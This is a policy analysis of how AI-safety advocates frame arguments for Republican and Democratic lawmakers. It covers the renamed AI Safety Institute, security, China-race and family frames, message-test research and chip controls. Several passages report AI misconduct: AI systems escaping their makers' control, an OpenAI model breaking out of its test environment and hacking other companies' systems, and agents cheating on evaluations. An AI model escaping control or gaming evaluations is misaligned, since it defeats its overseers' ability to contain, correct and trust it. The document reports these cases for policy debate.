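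Dean Ball, who later drafted much of the Action Plan, went further in *AI Safety Under Republican Leadership*, an essay in his newsletter *Hyperdimensional*. He thought Trump and the Republicans were "far better positioned to take major AI risks seriously than the Democrats", because Democrats attached all their other causes to the subject. His main example was the AI Risk Management Framework, voluntary guidance from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department agency that houses CAISI. In one passage, NIST recommends that companies consult environmental groups, civil society organisations and many others about issues including equity and the planet before releasing or using an AI system. Some state bills and laws had made the framework a minimum standard for compliance, which was turning this loose advice into a legal duty.

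Ball advised advocates to offer Republicans a narrow scientific project. Republicans who accepted that the major risks deserved study might hire good technical people, leave them alone to work, and form partnerships with the leading developers. He relied partly on a political science theory that Republicans rally around broad values, while Democrats assemble policies for the groups in their coalition. He also mentioned Trump's comments about AI, Trump's closeness to Elon Musk, and Ivanka Trump's promotion of *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays predicting very rapid AI progress. This was weak evidence about what Trump would do, because presidents hear many arguments they never act on. Ball called his essay an analysis and said nothing in it was a "prediction".

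Some of what Ball hoped for happened. The government kept its testing centre and signed agreements with more developers. The Action Plan told NIST to remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from the framework. Ball helped write the plan, so its agreement with his essay is no surprise. The administration also added a cultural cause of its own when, on the day it published the plan, Trump ordered agencies not to buy "woke" AI. The testing centre did not get the settled team of experts that Ball had imagined.

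A third proposal, a guide for people choosing AI safety projects, was more cautious about Republicans. It recommended projects that served American security and economic interests as well as safety, and warned against projects that openly opposed those interests. Its evidence was the party platform, Republican complaints that Biden's rules were burdensome, and remarks by people around Trump, such as Vivek Ramaswamy's support for making AI companies liable for harm. The guide acknowledged that there were few detailed Republican proposals.

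The guide correctly predicted that the administration would avoid binding limits on AI companies and that treaties centred on AI safety would fail. In September 2026 Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told the UN Security Council that governments should avoid new international structures that could constrain innovation, according to the law firm Wiley's *Executive Order Rebrands AI as "Super Intelligence"* (2026).

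Its predictions about institutions that might help were less accurate. It predicted that repealing Biden's order would dismantle the AI Safety Institute, which survived under another name. It also predicted tighter chip export controls and called a chip registry likely, but Trump rolled back Biden's broad controls in 2025. It suggested that the Defense Department might become a key ally of AI safety, but by 2026 the department was fighting Anthropic and denouncing effective altruism.

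The guide's most useful point was that a dramatic event could quickly change what was politically possible. After reports in 2026 of AI systems escaping their makers' control, Trump asked the leading companies for "tremendous self-policing". The technology changed at the same time as the framing, so it is difficult to judge how much the new frames achieved. None of the three proposals included a test of whether its wording persuaded Republicans better than the old wording.

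### Official language from Paris to "Super Intelligence"

Vice President JD Vance set the administration's tone at an AI summit in Paris on 11 February 2025. He said he had come to talk about opportunity and that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the AI future. He also said that some safety concerns remained, and he promised to keep AI free of ideological bias and to put American workers first. Those remarks were more useful to advocates than the line about hand-wringing. Three days later, Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. Vance has since kept to the same position. Robles (2026) reported in *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* that in September 2026 Vance praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them.

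The word "security" did not guarantee Republican agreement either. When Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced the AI Safety Institute's new name in June 2025, he complained that censorship and regulation had come in "under the guise of national security" (CIO Dive). A Republican who thinks Biden's officials abused the term may be as suspicious of "AI security" as of "AI safety" until someone names a specific attack.

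Trump's orders have combined language about security threats with a refusal to regulate. In the December order against state AI laws, the White House's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), he called Biden's policy an "attempt to paralyze this industry". In his June 2026 order on testing, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, he acknowledges "new national security considerations" but begins by rejecting "overly burdensome regulation". The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes the order's view of AI as "both a strategic asset and an emerging attack vector". The order provides for 30 days of early access to models, down from 90 in an earlier draft, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026).

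The vocabulary changed again in September 2026, when Trump ordered US agencies to call AI "Super Intelligence", or SI. He had tried the name out at the UN a week earlier, then asked his Truth Social followers to choose between "super" and "superior". According to *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'* (Stanciuc, 2026), 65% of more than 50,000 votes went to "super". The order uses the existing legal definition of AI, which covers any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for goals that people set. It gave Kratsios 60 days to propose a new definition to Congress. As Wiley explains, existing laws, regulations, contracts and grants keep the old term unless someone amends them.

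Officials have mostly adopted Trump's rebranding of AI as "Super Intelligence", though unevenly. Giella (2026), in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, found both terms on the State Department's page about its AI supply chain initiative, and "AI" in the names of half of the 12 projects in an Energy Department announcement about Super Intelligence. *Does the Trump Administration's Campaign to Rebrand AI as 'Super Intelligence' Matter?* (Hendrix, 2026) recounts that when a reporter asked Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin on 13 November whether AI might have caused a nationwide halt to flights, he replied, "We call it 'SI' around here". Mullin may have been joking, but Trump has called people who still say "artificial intelligence" the "enemy".

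Democrats are keeping the old term on principle. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, ordered state agencies to continue using it. Ted Lieu, who co-led the House task force on AI, guaranteed that from next year Congress would reserve "SI" for models close to real superintelligence. A staffer who copies the White House's language into a memo for a Democratic committee in January will therefore seem to be making a political statement.

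The simplest solution is to avoid both terms where possible. "Frontier models" or "the most capable models" is more precise and suits either reader. A draft bill should use the legal term, "artificial intelligence", while a formal letter to an agency can follow the agency's usage. Anyone who means machines that far surpass humans now has to say so explicitly. For example, Bernie Sanders wants Congress to ban superintelligence, but a ban using the order's definition of "Super Intelligence" would cover email spam filters.

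### How much changed at the AI Safety Institute

The institute changed its name to CAISI in June 2025 and, after the September order, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

The institute's original duties came from a strategy the Commerce Department published in May 2024 and a memorandum Biden signed that October. ANSI's *Commerce Department Releases Strategic Vision on AI Safety* (2024) lists risks to national security, public safety and individual rights as within the institute's scope. CSIS's *The Biden Administration's National Security Memorandum on AI Explained* describes the specific tasks the memorandum gave the institute. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* page lists its current duties.

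| Duty | In 2024 | In late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Dealing with developers | Government's "primary point of contact" for testing | Industry's "primary point of contact" for testing |
| Testing models | Voluntary tests of at least two frontier models before release, for threats to national security | Voluntary agreements and tests for "demonstrable risks", such as cyberattack and biological and chemical weapons |
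| Guidance | How to manage risks to safety, security and trustworthiness | How to measure and improve security |
| Individual rights | Within its scope | Not listed |
| Foreign models | Not a main task | Assess rivals' models, including hidden backdoors and foreign influence |
| Work abroad | Support global coordination on AI safety | Resist "burdensome" foreign regulation and secure US dominance of standards |

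MacKenzie of ARI saw the first renaming as "the continuation of the Institute's core mission under a new name" (*Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*), while Carvao (2025) saw a turn from managing long-term risk and public accountability toward innovation, speed and competition. MacKenzie was right about testing, since someone hired in 2024 to measure whether a model can help with a cyberattack could have kept doing the same work under all three names. But nearly everything else changed as Carvao described, and the centre lost its concern with rights and gained a duty to promote American industry abroad.

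The old institute was also more closely tied to national security than its name suggested. In his memorandum, Biden directed it to work with the National Security Agency on classified tests of models' hacking abilities, and a senior official in his administration called the memorandum the institute's formal charter. Lutnick's department renegotiated earlier agreements with developers before signing the new ones in May 2026, according to CDO Magazine's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation Expands Partnerships With Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

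The list of "demonstrable risks" omits loss of control, but some related work continues under other descriptions. The centre's research blog has covered AI agents that cheat on evaluations. In December 2025, the centre's projects listed in NIST's *Express Interest in Working With CAISI* included attacking AI agents to find their weaknesses. NIST has also published guidance on responding to incidents that occur while developers train and evaluate models, which is when a model might first get around its controls.

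The centre's ability to carry out its duties is a bigger concern than the duties themselves. Its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story carried by ABC News. Commerce hired a director in April 2026 and fired him within days. His replacement resigned after a few months, and NIST's head has been filling in. Two former officials told the AP that staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that the White House could soften or bury findings that embarrass the industry, while others think that being closer to Trump could bring the centre more money.

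The AP also reported that the centre had stopped publishing its research, and that Congress began asking why in August. However, NIST's list of recent work includes assessments of the Chinese models DeepSeek V4 and GLM-5.2, and the incident guidance carries the centre's newest name, so it must have appeared after the September order. Public reports on how safely American models behave seem to be missing, and Congress would need those to judge whether voluntary testing works.

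The centre, which has offices in Washington and San Francisco, still offers job applicants some of the most relevant technical work in government. It has looked to hire software engineers, AI researchers, cybersecurity experts and biologists. Applicants should find out who will run it, whether staff can publish results, and who outside NIST sees their findings first.

### Three frames for Republicans

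#### National security

The national security frame covers model theft, AI-assisted cyberattacks and weapons development, and loss of control. It has an advantage in Washington because agencies with money and legal powers already work on most of these problems. Biden's 2024 memorandum, for example, made protecting AI companies from foreign spies a counterintelligence priority. Democrats can use the frame without changing their position. Sullivan argued that security and trustworthiness would "enable us to move faster, not slow us down", because officials hesitate to use systems they don't trust.

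Loss of control is the hardest risk to frame as a national security threat, because a model can escape its developer's control without anyone intending harm, whereas theft, cyberattacks and weapons all involve an enemy. An advocate can still describe it in terms a security official would recognise, since a model that copies itself onto other people's computers behaves much like an intruder. But implying that a foreign government must be behind it would be misleading.

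The security frame also has drawbacks. Security agencies classify their work, so the public may learn little about what they find. They also have no particular reason to care whether AI treats a benefits claimant unfairly. And the frame has so far led to voluntary testing, well short of the mandatory checks many advocates want.

#### Competition with China

*President Trump's SI Strategy and Action Plan*, the administration's AI website, describes a "race to achieve global dominance in super intelligence". Advocates who use this frame accept the goal of beating China so that they can argue about how to do it. They argue that the United States can't win with systems that adversaries can steal or that Americans can't control. The frame also appeals to many Democrats, but opponents can reply that any new rule will slow American companies down. The evidence is mixed on whether the frame helps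 or harms the case for safety.

#### Families, faith, workers and states

The third frame presents AI as a threat to things conservatives want to protect. Geoffrey Miller, a conservative psychology professor, used it at the National Conservatism Conference in Washington in September 2025. The conference had about 1,200 registered attendees, including many staff from the administration. He said superintelligence would ruin human survival, education, work, marriage and religion.

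Miller began with extinction, but he had found many people oddly unconcerned about it. He therefore spent most of the talk on the future AI companies say they want. He argued that in that future, AI tutors would give companies control over what children believe, and permanent unemployment would make every family depend on the state. He also predicted that AI companions would replace husbands and wives, and that people would worship AI as a false god. He wanted a worldwide end to the development of superintelligence, and said that China and the United States were racing each other off a cliff.

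Miller's last point conflicts with the China frame. Someone who tells one office that America must win the race and another that nobody can win it is contradicting themselves, even if both offices respond well.

Miller judged the talk a success because of the questions it prompted and the interest from conservative media, including an interview with a contributor to Steve Bannon's programme. He didn't measure whether anyone changed their mind. Some people in AI safety object that many conservative complaints are about how AI is used, such as chatbots for children or machines that replace workers. A company could follow strict rules on both and still build a model it cannot control. This objection is sound against permanent alliances but weaker against cooperating on single votes, such as the defeat of the state-law moratorium.

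Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI made a broader appeal in *Why Conservatives Must Lead on Securing AI*, published by Townhall in June 2025. He reminded readers of social media censorship and the National Security Agency's surveillance programmes, and warned that powerful AI could help large companies and the government work together to spy on Americans. He also mentioned lost jobs, Chinese spies, attacks on power and water systems, and a new bioweapon that could kill hundreds of millions of people.

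Steinhauser's list gives most conservatives something to worry about, and he could name sympathetic politicians, including Josh Hawley and Florida's governor, Ron DeSantis. But he asked only for "proper safeguards" and didn't say what they were. A reader who fears government surveillance might want the state kept away from AI models, while one who fears bioweapons might want federal inspectors to test them. People meeting to discuss a bill would have to resolve that difference, which Steinhauser could leave open in an article.

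Respect for state authority is the part of this frame that translates most directly into votes, because it gives members a position on preemption. It isn't exclusively conservative, since Newsom also relied on it when he told California's agencies to ignore the federal name for AI.

### One concern written three ways

One concern is that a capable AI system might work around the measures meant to restrain it, and its developer might not notice or be able to stop it. An advocate might want Congress to require independent tests for this before developers release their most capable models.

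For an office interested in national security, the case could be:

> "An AI model that can hack into other people's computers may also be able to escape its developer's controls and spread to systems where nobody can shut it down. Congress should require independent testing for this ability before release, as we would want for models that could help build a weapon."

For one interested in competition with China:

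> "America gains nothing by building the most powerful AI before China does if the company that built it can't control it. Congress should require independent testing before release, so that our military and our allies can rely on American models."

And for one interested in families, workers and states:

> "If a company loses control of its AI, parents, workers and churches will live with the consequences of a risk they had no say in. Congress should require independent testing before release and leave states free to demand more."

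| Frame | Keeps | Drops | Distorts |
|---|---|---|---|
| National security | How control could fail and why it may be hard to restore | Slower or less dramatic failures, such as a model that quietly misleads its users | Makes hacking seem to be the only route to losing control |
| Competition with China | The developer's inability to control its model | The danger to people everywhere, including from Chinese models | Makes safety seem valuable mainly as a way to win |
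| Families, workers and states | The company's responsibility and the public's lack of consent | How a model might escape | Suggests a harm to particular communities when the danger is general |

All three versions contain the same request, independent testing before release, which makes them easier to compare and to defend. The third adds a position on preemption, so an advocate should use it only if they would say the same to a member who wants one national standard. The China version is the riskiest because a listener who values safety because it helps America win may abandon the tests as soon as someone shows that they cause delays.

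The security version is the best default for this concern because it explains the actual danger and depends least on the reader's politics. Replacing "may" with a real incident would improve it, if the writer accurately says whether the incident happened in a test or in ordinary use. The third version suits a member who already distrusts large technology companies and has little interest in security briefings.

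### A test for honest restatement

Before sending a restated case, the writer can ask whether they would be willing to defend each sentence as something they believe if it were read aloud in the other party's office. They might still choose different sentences for that audience. A Democrat may care more about workers and a Republican more about cyberattacks, and it is not dishonest to start with what the listener cares about.

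Each of the security sentences above should pass. "America must build superintelligence before China" fails if the writer privately wants everyone to stop building it. An advocate also fails by telling Republicans that AI companies are left-wing and Democrats that the same companies are Trump's allies. Each claim has some truth, but the advocate uses it to imply something about the whole industry that they would deny to the other party.

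Religious language needs more care. A Christian who believes that people may come to worship AI can say so to a church group and honestly defend the claim to a secular Democrat, even if doing so might be uncomfortable. An atheist who borrows the argument because it appeals to evangelicals could not honestly defend it to either audience.

The test detects insincerity but not mistakes. Miller told the conference that the more people know about AI, the higher they generally put the chance of doom. When a reader challenged this, he narrowed the claim to knowledge of AI risk and AI safety. He had presumably believed the broader version and would have defended it to anyone, but plenty of experts who build AI systems disagree with it. Miller also compared AI systems to immigrants who would take jobs and refuse to assimilate. He might well defend the comparison to Democrats, who would probably stop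 listening. The writer therefore has to check the facts separately and consider whether a sincere comparison will lose votes that the bill needs.

True sentences can also mislead by omission. If a writer mentions only voluntary tests in the Republican version of a memo but asks for fines in the Democratic version, both offices have reason to feel deceived. The easiest safeguard is to write the facts and the request once and adapt only the opening for each version. A colleague from the other party can then compare the versions before anyone sends them.

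Offices working on the same bill are likely to compare what advocates have sent them. Articles and talks from 2025 are still online, so from January the Democratic staff who run the committees can read what advocates told Republicans when Republicans were in charge.

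## Testing the China argument

Members of both parties in Congress like to describe AI as a race with China. That makes the race an obvious starting point for an advocate who wants Republican votes for safeguards, but most people who talk about it want something other than safeguards. At a committee meeting in January 2026, Brett Guthrie, the Kentucky Republican who chairs House Energy and Commerce, said the country "is in an AI arms race with China". In *Winning the AI 'arms race' holds appeal for both parties*, Mollenkamp called the remark routine. Earlier that month, Blake Moore, a Utah Republican, had worried aloud that members "just keep saying it" and asked what strategies they had.

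### One premise, two conclusions

The safety version of the argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. The United States must lead China in AI.
2. American developers would forfeit that lead if China stole their best models, or if the models proved too unsafe to use.
3. Safeguards against theft and failure therefore help the United States to lead.

An opponent can accept the first step, replace the second with the claim that rules slow American companies down while China keeps going, and conclude that Congress should leave the companies alone. The reasoning is equally good either way, so the dispute is over whether a particular safeguard protects more of the American lead than it uses up.

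Whether the China argument supports a security rule can easily change with how long the rule delays releases. Suppose, using invented numbers, that American developers are six months ahead, with a 20% chance that China steals a model and wipes out the lead. Their expected lead is 4.8 months. A security rule cuts the chance of theft to 5% but delays every release. If the delay is two weeks, the expected lead rises to about 5.2 months, so the rule helps. If the delay is two months, the expected lead falls to 3.8 months, and anyone who cares only about beating China should oppose the rule. An advocate who fears that a stolen model could harm people everywhere would still want the rule, but couldn't use the China argument to explain why.

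The China argument supports rules against theft fairly well, because theft gives the lead directly to a rival, but it is a poor argument for loss-of-control tests. These tests are most valuable when they find a serious problem and the company has to stop, which is also when someone who cares only about the lead has the most reason to ignore the result.

In 2026, members used the need to lead as a reason for very different policies, in statements that Mollenkamp and NOTUS collected.

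| Member | Policy the member was defending |
|---|---|
| Brett Guthrie, Republican, Kentucky | Letting the president waive some environmental rules for refineries that process critical minerals |
| Andy Barr, Republican, Kentucky | More coal production to power data centres |
| Alan Armstrong, Republican, Oklahoma | Building power plants, pipelines and data centres |
| Vince Fong, Republican, California | Avoiding more regulation now, because it "will stifle innovation" |
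| Gregory Meeks, Democrat, New York | Tighter limits on selling the most advanced chips to China |
| Brian Mast, Republican, Florida | Requiring certain chips to verify their location |

None of the six was arguing for tests of American models. Joe Khawam of the Law Reform Institute, which gets opposing groups to draft legislation together, told Mollenkamp that the competition with China is real, but that people use the China argument to "unlock" policies Congress should judge on their merits, such as preempting state laws and speeding up construction.

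*Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) goes further and calls the link between AI leadership and national security "a nearly irresistible argument against meaningful regulation", which overstates its force. The Senate removed the state-law moratorium in July 2025 even though the moratorium's supporters could invoke competition with China, and California enacted SB 53 two months later. Still, opponents of regulation readily cite China, and an advocate who opens with the AI race concedes much of their case.

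### What message tests have found

Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* quotes Samm Sacks, a senior fellow at the think tank New America, who says it is common knowledge in Washington that almost any proposal can succeed if its supporters link it to China. Nobody seems to have tested this claim on Congress, and none of the studies below measured an effect on congressional staff or votes.

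The best experiment on lawmakers predates ChatGPT. In late 2021 Daniel and Kaylyn Schiff, two of the political scientists who later identified the partisan triggers, worked with a nonpartisan AI think tank to email about 7,300 state legislators. They assigned six messages at random (Schiff and Schiff 2024, *In shaping AI policy, stories about social impacts are just as important*). Each message told a story, gave expert information, or described the think tank, and each framed AI as a matter of technological competition or ethics. One story was about growing competition between the United States and China, and another was about Robert Williams, whom police wrongly arrested because of facial recognition. The Schiffs recorded who clicked on a link and who registered for or attended a webinar.

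*Narratives and expert information in agenda‐setting* reports that, compared with the plain description, stories raised engagement by 34% and expert information raised it by 28%. These are relative increases, so if 100 of every 1,000 offices had responded to the plain email, about 134 would have responded to a story. Schiff and Schiff found that the competition and ethics messages did equally well, both overall and within each party.

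In 2021, Republican state legislators were no easier to reach with emails about competition than with emails about ethics. But this result is only about attention, because the emails invited people to a webinar and did not ask them to support a safeguard. State legislators also have less to do with China than members of Congress do. Researchers could settle the matter for Washington by sending congressional offices the same request for independent testing with different openings, then recording which offices took a meeting and which members later sponsored the bill.

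Recent research on voters is more plentiful but less direct. Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026) surveyed 3,488 adults in June. Among respondents, 54% of Republicans and 34% of Democrats, including people who lean toward each party, said American leadership in AI was extremely or very important to them. Democrats were more likely to think China was already ahead (43%, compared with 30% of Republicans), so telling them that America is losing may not make them care more about winning.

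Two polls tested whether voters would still support restrictions on AI if China might take the lead. Change Research surveyed 2,702 registered voters in April 2026, and a majority preferred stricter rules even if that might mean losing the lead to China. Swartz's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* reports that more Republicans chose regulation than opposed it, but gives no percentages by party. In an older poll by America's New Majority Project, 66% of Republicans and 64% of Democrats preferred policies that limit rapid AI development. Support for restrictions weakened when the poll raised the prospect of China taking the lead, but still only a minority chose fast development. Advocates who bring up China unprompted may therefore lose a few supporters.

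For *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence*, Toscano and Stone (2026) showed nearly 6,200 people quotations about AI without naming the speakers. David Sacks's call to "do everything we can to help our companies win" by cutting red tape got 35% agreement, while Josh Hawley's claim that AI works against "the working man" got 44%. Sacks's quotation did not mention China, so it tested the wish to win more than fear of a rival. The Institute for Family Studies, which published the survey, campaigns against preemption, though it quoted the speakers verbatim.

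Focus groups help explain how the argument can go wrong. In July and August 2026, the research firm Engagious asked conservative and liberal men and women to turn a dial as they listened to messages about AI risk. Its *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) reports that conservatives worried more than liberals about China getting advanced chips. Some conservative men also objected that nothing would bind China if the United States regulated itself. Most of those men supported a binding international agreement.

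A real incident did persuade conservatives about catastrophic risk. An OpenAI model had escaped its test environment and hacked into other systems, including those of the AI company Hugging Face. Warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei had not persuaded them in the first round. The firm did not assign messages at random or report how many people took part, and it changed several parts of the script between rounds, so the incident may not explain all of the difference. It is still a better opening than the race with China for an office that doubts the danger is real.

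### The security case in *Superintelligence Strategy*

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) makes a much more careful argument for treating AI as a national security problem. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang was then chief executive of Scale AI, a defence contractor. They name rival states, terrorists, and AI systems that slip out of human control as the three threats. This places loss of control alongside dangers that security officials already have budgets and staff to deal with.

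The paper also answers the claim that rules help China. Hendrycks and colleagues describe a "hands-off" strategy whose supporters oppose even tests for weapons capabilities because they think testing would hold back innovation. They reject this strategy as neither credible nor coherent on security grounds, because terrorists could use an untested model to make a pathogen or attack a power grid. This gives a Republican who cares about national security a reason to want testing regardless of which country is ahead.

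*Superintelligence Strategy* argues that a government project to build superintelligence first would be more likely to provoke an attack than to secure a lasting lead. If one country came close to building a superintelligence that could dominate the others, the paper predicts that its rivals would sabotage the project. They would start by spying and quietly corrupting the training process, then move to open cyberattacks, and bomb data centres as a last resort. The paper calls this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, and argues that it already exists.

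Hendrycks and colleagues also describe how rivalry makes people careless. Officials who consider defeat as bad as extinction might accept a chance of 10% or more of losing control of an AI system. Before the first atomic test, the physicist Arthur Compton set the acceptable risk of igniting the atmosphere at three in a million. A 10% risk would be more than 30,000 times higher. This passage is awkward for anyone who quotes the paper in support of racing, because Hendrycks and colleagues predict that the race itself will weaken the case for caution.

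Some people who worry about the same threats criticize the deterrence plan. David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, for instance, has described changes the plan would need before it could deter anyone. An advocate can use the paper's account of the threats without endorsing sabotage, but a well-read staffer will probably ask about the sabotage.

### What chip controls achieved

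Export controls on advanced chips are the best example of the China argument producing a policy that many people in AI safety wanted. The Biden administration introduced broad controls in October 2022. They restrict sellers and foreign buyers but put no duties on American AI developers, so the complaint that rules slow the country down has less force against them. Engagious found that both conservatives and liberals were willing to support six measures, including stronger controls.

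Hendrycks and colleagues would go further and treat AI chips like enriched uranium. Sellers would need a licence recording each chip and its recipient, inspectors would check that recipients still had their chips, and software in each chip would report its location to within tens or hundreds of kilometres. These measures are mainly meant to keep chips away from terrorists and small hostile states. In spring 2026, the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a bill that would require location checks on certain chips. Mast, the committee's chairman, defended the bill as a way of "winning the AI arms race" with China.

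The argument still reversed when the president changed. According to Transformer, Biden's officials defined winning as reaching human-level AI first, so they tried to deny China chips. For David Sacks, winning meant that "the world runs on the American technology stack". By that measure, a Chinese company buying American chips is a success, and Nvidia, which sells them, agreed. The Trump administration later allowed sales of some less advanced chips to China. Meeks accused it of using the controls as "a bargaining chip in tariff negotiations".

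An advocate who wants controls to last should therefore say what the controls are for. "Keep ahead of China" is compatible with either selling chips or withholding them. "Stop people who would misuse powerful AI from getting the computers needed to run it" rules out much more and also applies to buyers outside China.

### *The Manhattan Trap* and the value of winning

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue against the race argument using its own premises. They accept, for the sake of argument, that the first country to build superintelligence would gain a decisive military advantage, and that governments understand this and want above all to survive. They then examine what else these assumptions imply.

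A rival that understood the stakes would have reason to attack the project before it was finished, which could start a war. If the project survived, its owners would have to control a system more powerful than any army, developed too quickly to allow much safety research. If they did control it, a handful of people would have enough power to overrule Congress, the courts and the voters, which could end the liberal democracy the country had raced to protect.

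Katzke and Futerman model the choice as a trust dilemma, a game in which each side prefers to hold back if the other does too. In their illustrative scores, each country gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. A country should therefore hold back if it expects the other to hold back (10 rather than 2) and race if it expects the other to race (1 rather than 0).

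The trust needed to hold back depends on the value of winning. If the other side holds back with probability *p*, holding back has an expected score of 10*p* and racing has one of 2*p* + (1 − *p*). With these scores, holding back is better whenever *p* is above one in nine, or about 11%. If winning alone were worth 9, *p* would have to be above 50%. If it were worth more than 10, each side would race whatever the other did, which is the prisoner's dilemma. Much of the disagreement about the China argument is about the value of winning. People score it high if they expect a winner to enjoy safe and lasting dominance, and low if they expect war, loss of control or tyranny.

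The paper also shows how fear can make racing look sensible. Suppose American officials see a 10% chance of losing control of a superintelligence if they build one, and a 20% chance that China will build one if they don't. If they consider the two outcomes equally bad, they will build it. An agreement that cut the chance of China building one below 10% would reverse the decision, if officials could check that China was complying.

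Verification is the weakest part of the case. Katzke and Futerman expect a superintelligence project to be easy to distinguish from civilian AI. That looks less plausible now than it did in 2024, because the companies closest to superintelligence also sell chatbots to hundreds of millions of people. Hendrycks and colleagues add that militaries want many of the capabilities a moratorium would forbid, and that a treaty nobody can verify is worthless. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues are more hopeful. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), they argue that self-interest alone could lead countries to a moratorium.

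The two papers agree more than their titles suggest. Both oppose an American Manhattan Project for superintelligence and recommend inspections. They differ over whether the threat of sabotage or a negotiated agreement would do more to restrain governments. Katzke and Futerman also think the United States can pursue a general lead in technology without racing to superintelligence. An advocate can consistently support chip controls and better security at the laboratories while opposing the race, as long as they do not use "winning" to describe all three.

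### Whether China is running the same race

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher, has objected to describing AI development as a race for almost a decade. *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2017) examined the risks of that language and looked for descriptions of AI that would encourage collaboration. His 2026 chapter, *The Most Dangerous Fiction*, argues that the idea of a race to decisive advantage is false but could become true, as each side speeds up because it believes the other has.

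One of his co-authors set out the evidence in Transformer. AI+, China's most comprehensive AI plan, focuses on spreading AI through existing industries and does not mention superintelligence or artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most tasks. The latest five-year plan says only that China will "explore development paths" for general AI. Beijing has not gathered the country's computing power in one place, which a state project to build AGI would require. A Chinese participant at a 2025 conference in Shanghai said that America's talk of "global dominance" made it harder for people in China to argue for guardrails.

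This is good evidence against the claim that Beijing has already started a crash programme, but it does not show that China would stay out of a race. The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba have said they want to build AGI. A government could change its plans within a year or two, and would probably not announce a secret project. Ó hÉigeartaigh's argument also does not cover ordinary commercial and military competition, which is real. Transformer discloses that its main funder is Coefficient Giving, which the article lists among the groups that seem to have shaped Biden's approach to China.

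The history in the article complicates the security case. The day after Trump's inauguration in 2025, Wang took out a full-page newspaper advertisement to tell him that "America Must Win the AI War". Within about two months he had co-written *Superintelligence Strategy*, which warns against a bid for dominance. A busy congressional office is far more likely to remember the advertisement than the paper. Taiwan, where manufacturers make most of the best chips, is another concern. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that a race would make a crisis there more likely to end in fighting.

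### Two tests in November 2026

On 20 November the Republican chairs of two House committees published a report on Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (The Record, 2026) describes their findings. According to the report, American companies, including Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor, use the models because they are cheap, work well and are easy to adapt. The chairs called this a security risk that would take years to undo. They recommended barring the models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and building up American open models to replace them.

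This result from a strong version of the China argument would disappoint an advocate of safeguards. The limits may be sensible, since a developer could have put a hidden flaw in its model. But the recommendations would not require any American developer to test anything. Support for American open models could add to the danger that Hendrycks and colleagues describe, because a terrorist can download an American model as easily as a Chinese one, and nobody can recall it afterwards. Advocates could ask Congress to make this support conditional on developers testing their models for weapons and hacking abilities before release. They would have to justify that condition on security grounds, because it does not follow from a wish to beat China.

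The talks between Trump and Xi Jinping in Shenzhen that month tested the opposite assumption, that China will never agree to restraint. Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details (Thorbecke, 2026, *The AI arms race has a new front*). According to China's account, the two countries should keep AI "always under human control". Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had agreed that people must always be involved in military decisions made with AI, but Voice of America noted that no written statement from the talks included this. Axios reported that an earlier summit in September had produced a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting incidents.

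None of this amounts to an agreement in Katzke and Futerman's sense, because neither side has offered a way to check what the other is doing. But it does weaken the argument that rules at home are pointless while China refuses to talk. Trump's negotiations now make it politically safer for Republican members to support guardrails. The negotiations may also please Republican voters, who want him to negotiate with China on AI, according to a poll Rocco published for ARI in *Republicans Overwhelmingly Back White House's AI Oversight Proposals*. An advocate who spent 2025 telling offices that nobody could bargain with Beijing is less able to take advantage of this.

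### How the record will read to Democratic chairs

Democrats who take over committees in January will be open to some arguments about China. Meeks, the senior Democrat on Foreign Affairs, has made the China argument himself, and a memo on chip smuggling written for Mast should need few changes for Meeks.

Chairs who care most about jobs, electricity bills and the power of large companies have usually heard the AI race cited as a reason to put those concerns aside. Armstrong complained to NOTUS that some Democrats think climate change matters more than "winning the AI race". Greg Landsman, an Ohio Democrat, told the same reporter that the government was failing to protect people from extreme concentrations of wealth and the cost of data centres. Chellie Pingree of Maine said that members cannot simply call themselves pro-business when many of their constituents are losing jobs. A memo that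 opens with "America must win" will sound like the industry's argument to members like these. OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times in its comments on Trump's AI Action Plan, in support of requests that included faster data-centre construction and looser copyright limits on training data.

A Democratic chair who finds the same opening in a safety group's memo and an AI developer's submission may conclude that both come from one campaign. Safety groups are especially exposed to this suspicion because some of their donors own shares in AI companies.

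Before January, an organisation should reread what it sent to Republican offices and sort the claims. Warnings about stolen models or smuggled chips can stand. A claim that America has to win needs an explanation, and it is better to offer one than to wait for the question. The organisation might write:

> "In 2025 we argued that independent testing would help the United States stay ahead of China. We still think so, but we would support testing even if it narrowed that lead."

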